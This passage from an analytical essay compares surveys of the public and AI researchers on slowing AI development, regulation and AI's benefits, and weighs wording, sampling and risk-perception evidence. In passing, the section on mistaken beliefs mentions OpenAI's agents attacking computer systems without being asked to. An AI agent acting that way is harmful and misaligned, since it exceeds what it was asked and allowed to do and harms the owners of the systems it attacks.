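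In this survey, unlike in Pew's, the public and researchers disagreed about regulation, and much of the disagreement was about whether to act in advance. Among the public, 66% wanted governments to pass regulation now, compared with 41% of researchers. But researchers were more likely than the public to reject the idea that governments should never regulate these systems, by 78% to 70%.

Both groups thought AI with subjective experience was unlikely to exist in 2024 (the median researcher gave it a 1% chance and the median adult 5%). Some researchers who would support regulating today's chatbots may have seen no point in a law about something hypothetical. That would reconcile the two surveys, since experts could share the public's view that regulation is too weak in general but be slower to support a particular restriction before they see the need for it. If so, the two groups would agree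 less on an actual bill than their close agreement in Pew's survey suggests.

These answers are weaker evidence of attitudes toward the pace of AI in general. A person might oppose creating machines that can suffer but be happy for other AI to develop quickly. Dreksler and colleagues note that their results can't show whether support for restrictions came from concern for people, concern for the AI systems, or general caution.

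### A smaller survey from 2025

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared the 2025 survey answers of 212 members of the public with those of 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI). They recruited respondents through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, and more than half were born between 1981 and 1996.

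In this survey, 83% of the public and 46% of practitioners thought AI's present impact on society was negative. For its long-term impact, the figures were 77% and 51%, so the gap between the groups was 26 points rather than 37. The survey included only 76 practitioners, so their five-point increase could easily be noise.

Both groups were much less hopeful than those in Pew's survey. Loakman and Lin found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% and 17% in Pew's. Europeans may be more sceptical than Americans, or opinion may have become more negative in the year between the surveys. People with complaints about AI were also probably keener to fill in a voluntary questionnaire about it. Practitioners were more optimistic than the public in both surveys, by 23 points in Loakman and Lin's and 39 in Pew's.

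Surveys disagree on whether the public or experts are more opposed to training AI models on public data without explicit consent. Loakman and Lin found that 90% of the public were opposed, compared with 64% of practitioners. The UCL team asked a similar question and found academic researchers stricter than the British public. A quarter of the public in the UCL comparison said they didn't know, whereas people who volunteer for a survey on AI probably have firmer opinions. The UCL figures deserve more weight because they come from a much larger sample of researchers and a proper survey of the public.

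### The differences item by item

The largest differences in these surveys, of about 40 to 50 points, concern AI's benefits. Differences over harm are mostly smaller, and experts sometimes expect more harm than the public does, as with truck drivers. Voters were clearly more in favor of slowing AI down than experts were, though the size of that gap is uncertain. The two groups nearly agree on whether American regulation will be too weak, but they disagree about whether to regulate a hypothetical kind of AI in advance. A public that expects little benefit from AI has less to lose from a delay, so it could want a slower pace than experts do even where both have the same complaints about the government.

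In the table, a plus sign means that the public's share is higher, and the differences come from the rounded percentages.

| Opinion | Date of survey | Public | Experts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development should slow down or pause | October 2023 | Higher | Lower | At most about +39 |
| Governments should discourage AI with subjective experience | May 2024 | 41% | 24% | +17 |
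| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | August–October 2024 | 24% | 76% | −52 |
| AI will be good for the economy | August–October 2024 | 21% | 69% | −48 |
| AI will be good for medical care | August–October 2024 | 44% | 84% | −40 |
| AI will be good for the United States | August–October 2024 | 17% | 56% | −39 |
| AI will be good for elections | August–October 2024 | 9% | 11% | −2 |
| AI's long-term impact on society will be negative | 2025 | 77% | 51% | +26 |
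| AI will lead to fewer jobs | August–October 2024 | 64% | 39% | +25 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | August–October 2024 | 33% | 62% | −29 |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | August–October 2024 | 35% | 20% | +15 |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | August–October 2024 | 66% | 70% | −4 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | August–October 2024 | 62% | 53% | +9 |
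| Little or no confidence in companies to be responsible | August–October 2024 | 59% | 55% | +4 |
| US regulation of AI will not go far enough | August–October 2024 | About 60% | 56% | About +4 |
| Governments should regulate AI with subjective experience now | May 2024 | 66% | 41% | +25 |

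## How wording, timing and sampling change the size of the gap

The only matched question about pace dates from October 2023, so a more recent figure for the gap requires subtracting one survey's result from another's. The obvious way is to take AP-NORC's 64% from September 2026 and subtract the 34.7% of researchers who told Grace and colleagues in October 2023 that they preferred slower progress, which gives a gap of 29 points. Other subtractions that are no worse give gaps of 5 to 37 points.

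### What the 29 points compare

AP-NORC asked Americans to judge the pace of AI in their own country at the time of the poll. Grace and colleagues asked researchers around the world which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The AP-NORC poll took place during those five years, which run to October 2028, so the Americans were judging a pace that was still in the future when the researchers answered.

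This matters most for the 26.9% of researchers who chose "current speed". If AI has progressed faster since 2023 than it was progressing then, they have had more speed than they asked for and could now say "too fast" without having changed their minds. Adding them to the 34.7% gives 61.6%, within 3 points of the American public. Not all of them would say it, since some probably meant that AI should continue at whatever pace came naturally. But researchers didn't expect the years after 2023 to be so eventful. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help within 27 years. Three years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof doesn't strictly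 meet the forecast's condition, but it came far sooner than the forecast implied.

Pairing surveys by date gives two very different gaps. In August 2023, 72% of American voters preferred slowing AI development, 37 points more than the share of researchers who did two months later. In 2026, more than half of the researchers in the survey that Sandle reported favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, less than 14 points below the public's 64% in the AP-NORC survey. Either the gap has shrunk by more than half or at least one of these samples is unusual.

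Changing the country and the form of the question has an even larger effect. *What does the public think about AI? UK, 2024* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results of Public First's British poll, in which 40% of adults would slow the development of advanced AI, 35% would keep to about the present pace and 10% would accelerate it. The 40% is only 5 points above the researchers' figure, or 12 points if Britons who gave no opinion are excluded. One likely reason for the small gap is that the question asked what "we" should do, and a person can think AI is moving too fast but still doubt that anyone should try to slow it.

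Only the researchers had to assume that all projects would change speed together, which probably raised their support for slowing and made the gap look smaller than it was. The British poll gives some idea of how much competition affects people's answers. When respondents chose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if China took the lead, 43% chose responsibility and 39% chose the frontier. The cautious side led by only 4 points, compared with 30 points when the choice was between slowing and accelerating.

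| Public | Researchers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 72% of US voters preferred slowing, August 2023 | 34.7% preferred slower progress, October 2023 | 37 |
| 64% of US adults said "too fast", September 2026 | 34.7% preferred slower progress, October 2023 | 29 |
| 64% of US adults said "too fast", September 2026 | More than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, 2026 | Under 14 |
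| 40% of British adults would slow advanced AI, 2024 | 34.7% preferred slower progress, October 2023 | 5 |
| 64% of US adults said "too fast", September 2026 | 61.6% preferred the 2023 speed or slower, October 2023 | 2 |

The size of the gap also depends on the statistic used. Among Americans, "too fast" led "too slow" by 56 points, while researchers preferred faster progress to slower by 3.7 points. The gap between these net scores is about 60 points, compared with 29 points when a different statistic is used for the same two surveys.

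The public and experts differ little on regulation. About 60% of the public and 56% of experts told Pew that they worried more about too little regulation than too much. McClain and colleagues give margins of error of ±1.6 points for the public and ±3.1 for the experts, which combine to ±3.5, so a difference of about 4 points is barely more than chance would produce. The same pair of surveys found a 39-point difference over whether AI would be good for the country, so matched wording does not explain the small gap on regulation. Advocates can accurately cite these surveys to show either disagreement or agreement.

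### Who the experts are

That 39-point difference depends partly on how many of the experts were men. Since 63% of the men, 36% of the women and 56% of all the experts told McClain and colleagues that they expected a positive effect, the share of men, m, satisfies

63m + 36(1 − m) = 56

so m is 20/27, or about 74%, which is also the share of men that Pew lists in its appendix. Equal numbers of men and women would put the experts at 49.5% and cut the gap to about 33 points. Comparing like with like gives the same result. Male experts were 41 points more positive than men in the public (63% to 22%), female experts were 24 points more positive than women in the public (36% to 12%), and the average of the two is 32.5.

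This correction is useful for finding out how much of the gap comes from expertise itself. But if about three-quarters of AI experts really are men, 56% is the better estimate of what experts think, and a government that consults them will hear that view.

The public's figure can also be adjusted to match the experts' demographics. With the experts' mix of men and women, about 20% of the public would be positive, leaving a gap of 36 points. Ethnicity makes a bigger difference because half of the experts were Asian, and McClain and colleagues found that 31% of Asian adults in the public expected a positive effect, compared with 15% of White adults. Matching the experts' ethnic mix would raise the public's figure from 17% to about 24%. If the two adjustments add up, the public's figure becomes 27% and the gap 29 points. This estimate is rough because Pew's figure for Asian adults covers only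 English speakers and Pew published no breakdown by gender and ethnicity together. Still, it suggests that about a quarter of the gap comes from who becomes an AI expert in America rather than from what experts know.

Surveying more company staff would instead widen the gap. Only 21% of the experts worked for private companies, and 63% of those expected a positive effect, compared with 55% of experts at universities. In a sample split evenly between the two groups, about 59% would expect a positive effect, and the gap would grow to 42 points.

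Pew didn't separately count people who work at the firms building the most capable systems. Leaving them out hardly changes an average. If they made up 5% of a sample and were 20 points more likely than everyone else to favor slowing AI development, including them would move the total by one point. But leaving them out is a serious problem for anyone who thinks inside knowledge should count for more, because an average of published researchers doesn't show what a small group of insiders thinks.

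### Small samples and low response rates

Weighting makes a sample more representative but less precise, because some people's answers count more than others'. The *design effect* measures this loss of precision. Dividing the number of respondents by it gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. For the 396 voters in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, the design effect was 2.8, so the sample was as precise as a simple random sample of about 141 people. The margin of error on a share near one half is therefore 1.96 × √(0.25/141), or about ±8 points, compared with ±5 for 396 unweighted voters. The 118 experts had a margin of ±9, and the margin on the difference between the groups is about ±12. If a survey of this size found a gap of 30 points, it would be good evidence that the groups differ, but the true gap could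 still be 20.

The main finding, that voters wanted slower development than experts, still holds after the correction. If Gruetzemacher and colleagues calculated their chi-squared value of 56 from all 396 voters, counting them as 141 would reduce it to roughly 40. That is still far above 16.3, a value that chance alone would rarely exceed.

Low response rates are harder to correct for. About 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, compared with 12% for Pew's experts, 7.6% for the UCL survey and 1.5% for Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The share who didn't answer ranges only from 85% to 98.5%, so for a given difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents, the lowest response rate produces only slightly more bias than the highest. A very low rate is worrying mainly because the few who answer are more likely to be unusual.

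Non-response could explain the whole 29-point gap only if 69% of the researchers who ignored the AI Impacts invitation favoured slowing AI, about 34 points more than among those who answered. That is hard to believe, because the invitation was vague and the survey team's checks for response bias found little. A 10-point difference is quite believable, and it would widen or narrow the gap by 8.5 points, depending on its direction.

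How a survey team recruits affects who answers. Pew's first invitations to experts produced very few completed surveys, so Pew rewrote the invitations to stress the topic's importance, which may have attracted people with strong views on AI. Payment is a safer way to get more responses. Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, got substantially more responses from the paid group, and then offered the payment to everyone. They cite an analysis suggesting that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get responses from about 10%, so their 15% response rate is respectable.

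Surveys of the public also have sampling problems. Dreksler and colleagues examined a database of academic and other studies and found that, of the 112 they could classify, only 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without quotas or weights. The large American polls on the pace of AI development use much better samples, but a comparison that takes its public figure from a typical academic study may rely on a weaker one.

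### Questions that favour one answer

*Agreement bias* is the tendency to say yes to any statement that sounds reasonable. One sign of it is that majorities accept two statements that seem to conflict. In the British poll, 76% wanted the government to require labels on AI-generated content, and 56% agreed that "we" should move cautiously before making new laws on AI, so at least 32% must have given both answers. The two views are compatible, since labels are a modest rule, but agreement bias would produce the same pattern.

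Respondents who say yes to everything usually have a small effect on the measured gap. Suppose they make up 8% of an opt-in panel, as Pew found in its 2021 test, and 60% of the other respondents support slowing AI development. The poll will then show 63% support. If the experts read their questions more carefully, the gap grows by 3 points.

Many people also form an opinion only when a pollster asks for one. Dupont and colleagues found that 40% of British adults hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence, yet 72% had a view on whether it was a good idea. At least 12% were therefore judging a project they had just learned about. Their answers may be sensible, but they rest on little more than the question, so a different description could easily change them. Researchers' answers are less sensitive to wording because most researchers have heard the arguments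 before.

Adding details to a survey question can turn minority support into majority support. When asked simply whether AI should diagnose patients, 38% of British adults were in favour, 35% were against and 27% were unsure. Support rose to 73% if a doctor double-checked the result, and more than two-thirds were opposed if patients had no choice. A question about "slowing AI" leaves at least as much unspecified, including how long the delay would last and what its downsides would be. If the public imagines a delay with no downsides while researchers imagine a cancelled grant, the two groups are answering different questions even when the wording is the same.

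A sponsor who wants a particular result can get it through the choice of questions alone. When the campaign group ControlAI asked British adults about halting the development of superintelligence, it mentioned no drawback, and 73% were in favour. The Center for Data Innovation, which published the Public First poll and favours wide adoption of AI, included the question about letting China take the lead, and 43% chose the cautious answer. The polls covered the same country less than a year apart, yet the cautious answers differ by 30 points, slightly more than the supposed gap between Americans and researchers. Sponsorship can't explain the whole difference, because the questions differ in subject as well as in the drawbacks they mention.

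Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on reducing AI risk, funded the AI Impacts expert survey. If that influenced the questions, it would probably have raised support for slowing AI, yet only about a third of researchers wanted slower progress.

### Experiments with wording

Two polls that differ in wording usually differ in sample and date as well. An experiment avoids this by putting different versions of a question to similar people at about the same time. A dramatic example is the lightning experiment that Karger and colleagues published in 2023, which Grace and colleagues cite.

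Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the chance, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample the odds of various events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million. The first estimate is 600,000 times the second.

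The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Asking for a percentage nudges people toward an answer between 1 and 99, while showing them a list of rare events nudges them toward a tiny one, and it isn't clear that either figure reflects what they really think. The median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction within 100 years, so researchers look two and a half times as worried as the public if the comparison uses the graduates' percentages, and 1.5 million times as worried if it uses their odds.

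Researchers' forecasts also shift with the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify.

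Other changes made little difference. When Grace and colleagues added work on biased AI models to the examples of safety research they gave some researchers, support for giving such research more priority didn't change significantly. Dreksler and colleagues describe a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe in which people gave much the same answers about which applications used "AI" as about which used "robots". Wording seems to affect estimates of remote events far more than it affects preferences or everyday judgements. Questions on pace ask for a preference, so wording may affect the answers less, although none of these experiments varied a pace question.

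The order of questions may matter more. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about the pace of AI development only after respondents had rated 18 dangers, including terrorist attacks and human extinction, and they presented the choice of pace as a response to "risks from advanced AI". Spending ten minutes thinking about these dangers probably made slowing more attractive to everyone. If it influenced voters more than experts, who were more used to the subject, even this matched survey exaggerates the gap.

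### A checklist for published comparisons

A reader who meets a claim that the public and experts disagree about AI can test it with a few questions:

1. Did both groups see the same words and the same possible answers, including "not sure"?
2. How many months separate the surveys, and what happened in AI during them?
3. Do both questions cover the same countries and assume the same behaviour from rivals?
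4. Where did the experts come from, and what share of those invited replied?
5. How many people is each sample worth after weighting?
6. Who chose the questions, and would that sponsor's opponents accept the wording?
7. Does the question mention a cost, and is it the same cost for both groups?
8. What did everyone else answer?

How pessimistic the public appears can depend on which survey answers are reported. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of the 2023 ONS survey, in which 28% of British adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and the largest group, at 43%, thought the two were equal. The 28% figure suggests low pessimism on its own, but high pessimism when compared with the 14%.

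### How much of the gap survives

The 29-point figure fails the first three tests, but a gap between American voters and AI researchers almost certainly existed in October 2023. The matched survey found a gap of at most about 39 points, and the best mismatched pair from that year gives 37. With allowance for question order and a modest non-response bias, the true gap was probably between 20 and 35 points.

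The evidence for late 2026 is much thinner. If the new survey of researchers is sound, the gap is now below 14 points, but if its sample leaned towards safety specialists, the gap could still be 25 points or more. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because the public is keener on slowing AI than the researchers are in every pairing in the table. The disagreement about AI's benefits has held up better, remaining at around 30 points even after generous corrections for gender and ethnicity.

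## Testing whether the public is mistaken

The argument that the public is mistaken starts from how little most people know about AI. In 2024, many British adults did not know that leading companies were trying to build superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". People who know this little have to learn about the danger from films and headlines, which favour stories in which AI goes badly wrong. They may then ask for a slowdown they wouldn't want if they understood the technology. In 2023, more than half of AI researchers held roughly this view of public concern.

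Ignorance alone doesn't predict fear, since someone who knows nothing about AI could just as easily think it harmless. An explanation based on ignorance must also include a reason why people would worry too much rather than too little, and research on risk perception offers one.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why people fear some hazards much more than the death toll seems to justify. They asked groups including college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate 30 hazards. How much people dreaded a hazard and how likely they thought an accident was to kill predicted their risk ratings almost perfectly. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. People saw it as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. X-rays also involve radiation, but people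 saw them as more familiar and much less dreadful.

AI has more in common with nuclear power than with X-rays. Few people feel they had a choice about it, its workings are obscure, and the worst outcome anyone describes is the end of humanity. News coverage may add to public concern. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, proposed a framework to explain why risks that experts consider relatively minor often cause strong public concern. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, in the months after ChatGPT's release put AI in the news. The figure was still 52% in June 2026, though a media scare would normally have faded by then.

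The same psychology can make people worry too little. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* contrasts West Nile virus, which people feared because it was new and uncertain, with particulate air pollution, which they feared less than the scientific evidence warranted because it was always there. AI may be moving from the first category to the second as people get used to it. If regular users worry less, that could mean they understand the risk better, or only that the danger no longer feels new.

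People judge a hazard by more than its average annual deaths. They also care about whether it could kill many at once or threaten future generations, and Slovic and his colleagues didn't conclude that this makes them irrational about risk. Even by a simple count of deaths, the risk from AI wouldn't be minor. If the median researcher's 5% is read as a chance of extinction alone, it implies an expected 400 million deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. The typical expert doesn't think the risk is trivial, so the public can hardly be exaggerating a risk that experts dismiss.

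### Whether experts judge risk better

Experts and the public disagree about risks, but their disagreement doesn't show who is right. In *Risk Perceptions*, Ann Bostrom describes a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from about the same time, the public was most worried about chemical waste and water pollution.

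*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared how experts and the public judge risk. It found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social background, which itself affects how people see risk. The same problem affects comparisons on AI, where the experts' gender and ethnicity seem to account for about a quarter of the gap between experts and the public on whether AI will be good for the United States.

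Experts may be more accurate than laypeople even though there is little evidence that they are. According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, only one earlier study had checked the accuracy of both groups' estimates. Its 15 experts estimated the number of deaths from various causes more accurately than laypeople did, which is some evidence in favour of expertise, though the sample was tiny. Wright and colleagues compared insurance underwriters with university students and found that both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood.

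All these researchers could compare people's answers with death statistics, but no such statistics exist for an AI catastrophe. Their findings are therefore a reason not to assume that AI experts are right about the danger, but they can't show that the public is right.

### The deficit model and what it predicts

Scholars of science communication use the term *deficit model*, usually as a criticism, for the view that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge and would drop their opposition if they learned more. One objection follows from Slovic's work. Someone may already know that nuclear accidents are rare and still object to nuclear power because an accident could be catastrophic. Telling them that accidents are rare won't change their mind.

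Another objection is that experts may not agree on what to teach. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared toxicologists' views of chemical risks with the public's. It found public misconceptions that experts should correct. But toxicologists in industry, universities and government also differed from one another, and the profession was sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people. The paper suggests that such disagreements may contribute to public controversy as much as ignorance does. AI researchers were similarly divided in 2023 over whether progress should be faster or slower, so a well-informed member of the public could have taken either side.

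Despite these objections, the public could still be mistaken about AI. If this explains the gap between the public and experts, support for slowing should fall by a large amount as people learn more about AI, use it more or receive better information about it. The gap in October 2023 was probably between 20 and 35 points, so a difference of 3 points between the best and worst informed members of the public would leave nearly all of it unexplained.

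Pollsters have more often related knowledge and use of AI to support for regulation than to support for slowing AI development. Support for regulation is a poor substitute because experts and the public barely differ on it, so people could adopt the experts' views completely and still want as much regulation as before. The expected benefits of AI are a better measure because the two groups differ most on them.

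### Evidence on knowledge

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it themselves. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including the United States and Britain. In three of the questions, respondents had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as a feared consequence of AI. About 23% got all three right. They scored 0.26 points higher than the rest on a seven-point scale of agreement that AI requires regulation, after allowing for country, age, education, income and several attitudes.

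Less knowledgeable respondents were slightly less keen on regulation, which is the opposite of what the deficit model predicts, but careless answers might explain the difference. About 39% of respondents failed an attention test, though the test was demanding. People who answer at random will usually fail a knowledge quiz, and their answers on a seven-point scale will average 4, well below the survey's overall average of 5.28. They would therefore make the less knowledgeable group look less keen on regulation than it is.

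Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment that comes closer to the question of pace. Each respondent compared nine pairs of invented regulations, some meant to strengthen people's safety and others to strengthen innovation. Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it aimed at safety, and this preference was similar whether or not they had passed the quiz. But it was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of the three. Something about being well off seems to make people less cautious about AI, while knowing a few facts about it does not. The quiz was basic, though, and a harder one might have given a different result.

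Education is a rough guide to knowledge. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Among both people with a four-year degree and those with no education beyond high school, 48% gave AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society. Graduates were more likely to give it one of the two highest ratings for benefit (28% versus 21%) and to support industry funding of AI research (61% versus 39%). They were therefore as worried as the less educated group but expected more benefit, which gives them a larger B in the decision rule.

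People who say they know a lot about AI are both more worried and more excited than people who say they know little. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 50% of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be at least somewhat excited (44% versus 12%). Confidence probably explains part of this, since people who feel sure of their knowledge may give stronger answers of every kind. Dreksler and colleagues found a similar mixture in earlier research, with people who understand more about AI often more optimistic but sometimes also more worried about particular risks.

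### Evidence on use

The best recent figures on AI use come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 1,320 American adults interviewed between 16 June and 19 July. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, light users less often, and non-users not at all. The expectations in the table are for the next 10 years. The medical research figure comes from the previous round of interviews, in February and March.

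| Opinion | Heavy users | Light users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 29% | 40% | 54% |
| AI's impact on the US will be positive | 29% | 14% | 9% |
| AI will be good for medical research | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 63% | 70% | 71% |

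Heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country, well beyond the margin of error of about ±9 points for groups of this size. This is the strongest evidence that the public is mistaken. The two groups differed by 8 points on regulation, which is within the margin of error, and most heavy users still thought the government had done too little.

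Heavy users were no less pessimistic than non-users about jobs and privacy. The two groups differed mainly over what AI might do well, as did graduates and people with less education. If the public is mistaken, it may be underrating AI's benefits more than overrating its dangers. That would still be a lay error, but a different one from the exaggerated fear usually blamed on films and headlines.

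People's views on AI also seem too stable to be mere reactions to the latest headline. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both rounds, and their expectations for the country correlated at 0.64 between rounds, where 1 would be a perfect match. Those expectations were about as stable as how often people reported using AI, which correlated at 0.66.

Changes over time fit the lay error explanation badly. If experience with AI reliably reassured people, concern should have fallen as familiarity and use grew. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who said they were at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and familiarity grew in every age group. Yet the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30 it rose from 36% to 47%, the largest increase in any age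 group. Pew's measure of concern stayed almost level from 2023 to 2026, while the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled.

Attitudes may also depend on what people are familiar with. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, finds that people with practical experience of an AI application usually view it more positively. However, some of the research suggests that people who know the task being automated may be less supportive. A translator, for example, might notice mistakes in a machine translation that a tourist would miss.

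### Why these correlations do not establish cause

Heavy users may be positive about AI because using it reassured them, or they may use it because they were already positive. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), 12.8% of people who saw AI as a big risk to society had adopted generative AI, compared with 26.1% of those optimistic about its effect on society. At these rates, in a population with equal numbers of each group, about two-thirds of users would be optimists even if using AI had never changed anyone's mind.

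The Annenberg figures suggest that something like this may have happened in 2026. In the spring, non-users were no more negative than light users (46% and 47%). By the summer, non-users were 14 points more negative than light users, although opinion in the whole sample had hardly changed. Over the same months, the share of adults who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Some people who disliked AI may have stopped using it, which would have made the non-user group more negative. But each round included only about 200 to 250 non-users, so chance could also explain much of the change.

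A third factor, such as a person's job, could also affect both use and opinion. An office worker whose employer pays for AI tools may use them daily and expect to gain from them, while a warehouse worker may do neither. Comparing Gallup's figures from different years doesn't show whether the people who learned more about AI were the ones who turned against it, and AI itself changed between the surveys.

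A proper test would randomly assign some non-users to use an AI system for several months, then compare their views on the pace of AI development with those of the non-users who went without. The next best test would follow individuals as their use changes. Annenberg interviewed most of its panel members twice, so its data could support such an analysis, but the published tables show only how opinion changed overall.

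### Evidence on information

Giving people information is closer to an experiment, but the effect depends on the information. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites research in which support for regulation tended to rise when people became aware of specific risks, such as discrimination by automated systems. People who heard only about new medicines might well become less supportive. To support the deficit model, a study would have to show that people become less worried after hearing a fair account of both sides.

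The event at Harvard in March 2026 had some features of a fair account. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after.

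*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change. The biggest shift, an average rise of 12 points, was among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

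These results are weak evidence against the idea that more information always calms people down. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already far more worried than AI researchers. The speaker also helped to write the study. Newcomers may simply have moved towards the speaker's view, and a sceptical speaker might have moved them just as far in the other direction. Experts barely changed their views, which fits this explanation because they had probably heard the arguments before.

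Deliberative polls and citizens' juries can provide a fairer test. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefings, let them question experts from several sides and discuss the issue in small groups, and then repeat the survey. A citizens' jury is similar but smaller, with perhaps one or two dozen people who hear witnesses and make recommendations. A jury can show which arguments people find convincing after several days' thought, but it is too small to measure a change in public opinion.

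To test whether the public is mistaken, a deliberative poll would have to ask participants about the pace of AI development before and after a briefing. It would also have to ask a control group that received no briefing, in case the news changed people's minds in the meantime. The experts giving the briefing would need to include people who disagree about whether slowing would work, since a briefing that covered only how AI is built would leave out the main point of dispute. The Harvard survey found that attendees' concern about risk rose, but it didn't ask about pace, so it doesn't show whether their support for slowing changed.

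### Mistakes of fact and uncertain forecasts

Some beliefs about AI are plainly false, and a minority of people hold them. In an October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 9% of Americans agreed that an AI system connected to the internet will never make things up, and 18% agreed that a well-written prompt will always get the truth. The survey also found that 42% agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, which looks less plausible since OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. All three beliefs make AI seem safer than it is. Correcting them would probably make people more worried, as would learning what experts expect for truck drivers.

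Support for slowing AI development depends more on forecasts, such as how likely a disaster is and whether a few extra years would make it less likely. People can be wrong about these too, but nobody can yet show it the way they can show that a chatbot invents facts. Researchers also disagree about the forecasts. In 2023 their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was more than three times their median of 5%. A member of the public who says 15% is therefore well above the median researcher but close to the mean, and calling that answer a mistake assumes that the median is right.

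The Annenberg figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap might come from the public being mistaken. Suppose that heavy use causes the difference in attitudes, and that everyone in America became a heavy user and adopted heavy users' current views. The share expecting AI to have a positive impact on the country would rise from 18% to 29%. In Pew's 2024 survey, which asked about 20 years rather than 10, experts were 39 points more positive than the public, so an 11-point rise would close a little over a quarter of that difference. If the same fraction applied to attitudes toward the pace of AI development, it would account for about 6 to 10 points of a gap of 20 to 35.

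The true figure is probably lower, because some of the difference between users and non-users must come from who chooses to use AI. It could be higher if deeper knowledge matters more than use. A person can use a chatbot every day and learn a lot about what it is good for, but very little about whether slower development would make later chatbots safer.

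## Testing whether the two groups want different things

Lay error probably explains only part of the gap over slowing, and different values could account for much of the rest.

### Same probabilities, opposite conclusions

Under the decision rule, slowing is worthwhile when Δp × H > B. In an illustrative example, a researcher and a truck driver both think slowing AI would cut the chance of a grave harm by two percentage points. Both count the harm as a loss of 100 units, so slowing is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2 units to each. The researcher expects to lose 3 units in salary and missed discoveries from a delay, while the driver expects to lose nothing. The researcher should therefore oppose slowing and the driver should support it.

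Changing the weights reverses either verdict.

| Person | H | Δp × H | B | Favours slowing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 100 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Researcher who minds the harm twice as much | 200 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Driver | 100 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Driver who also counts patients waiting for new medicines | 100 | 2 | 4 | No |

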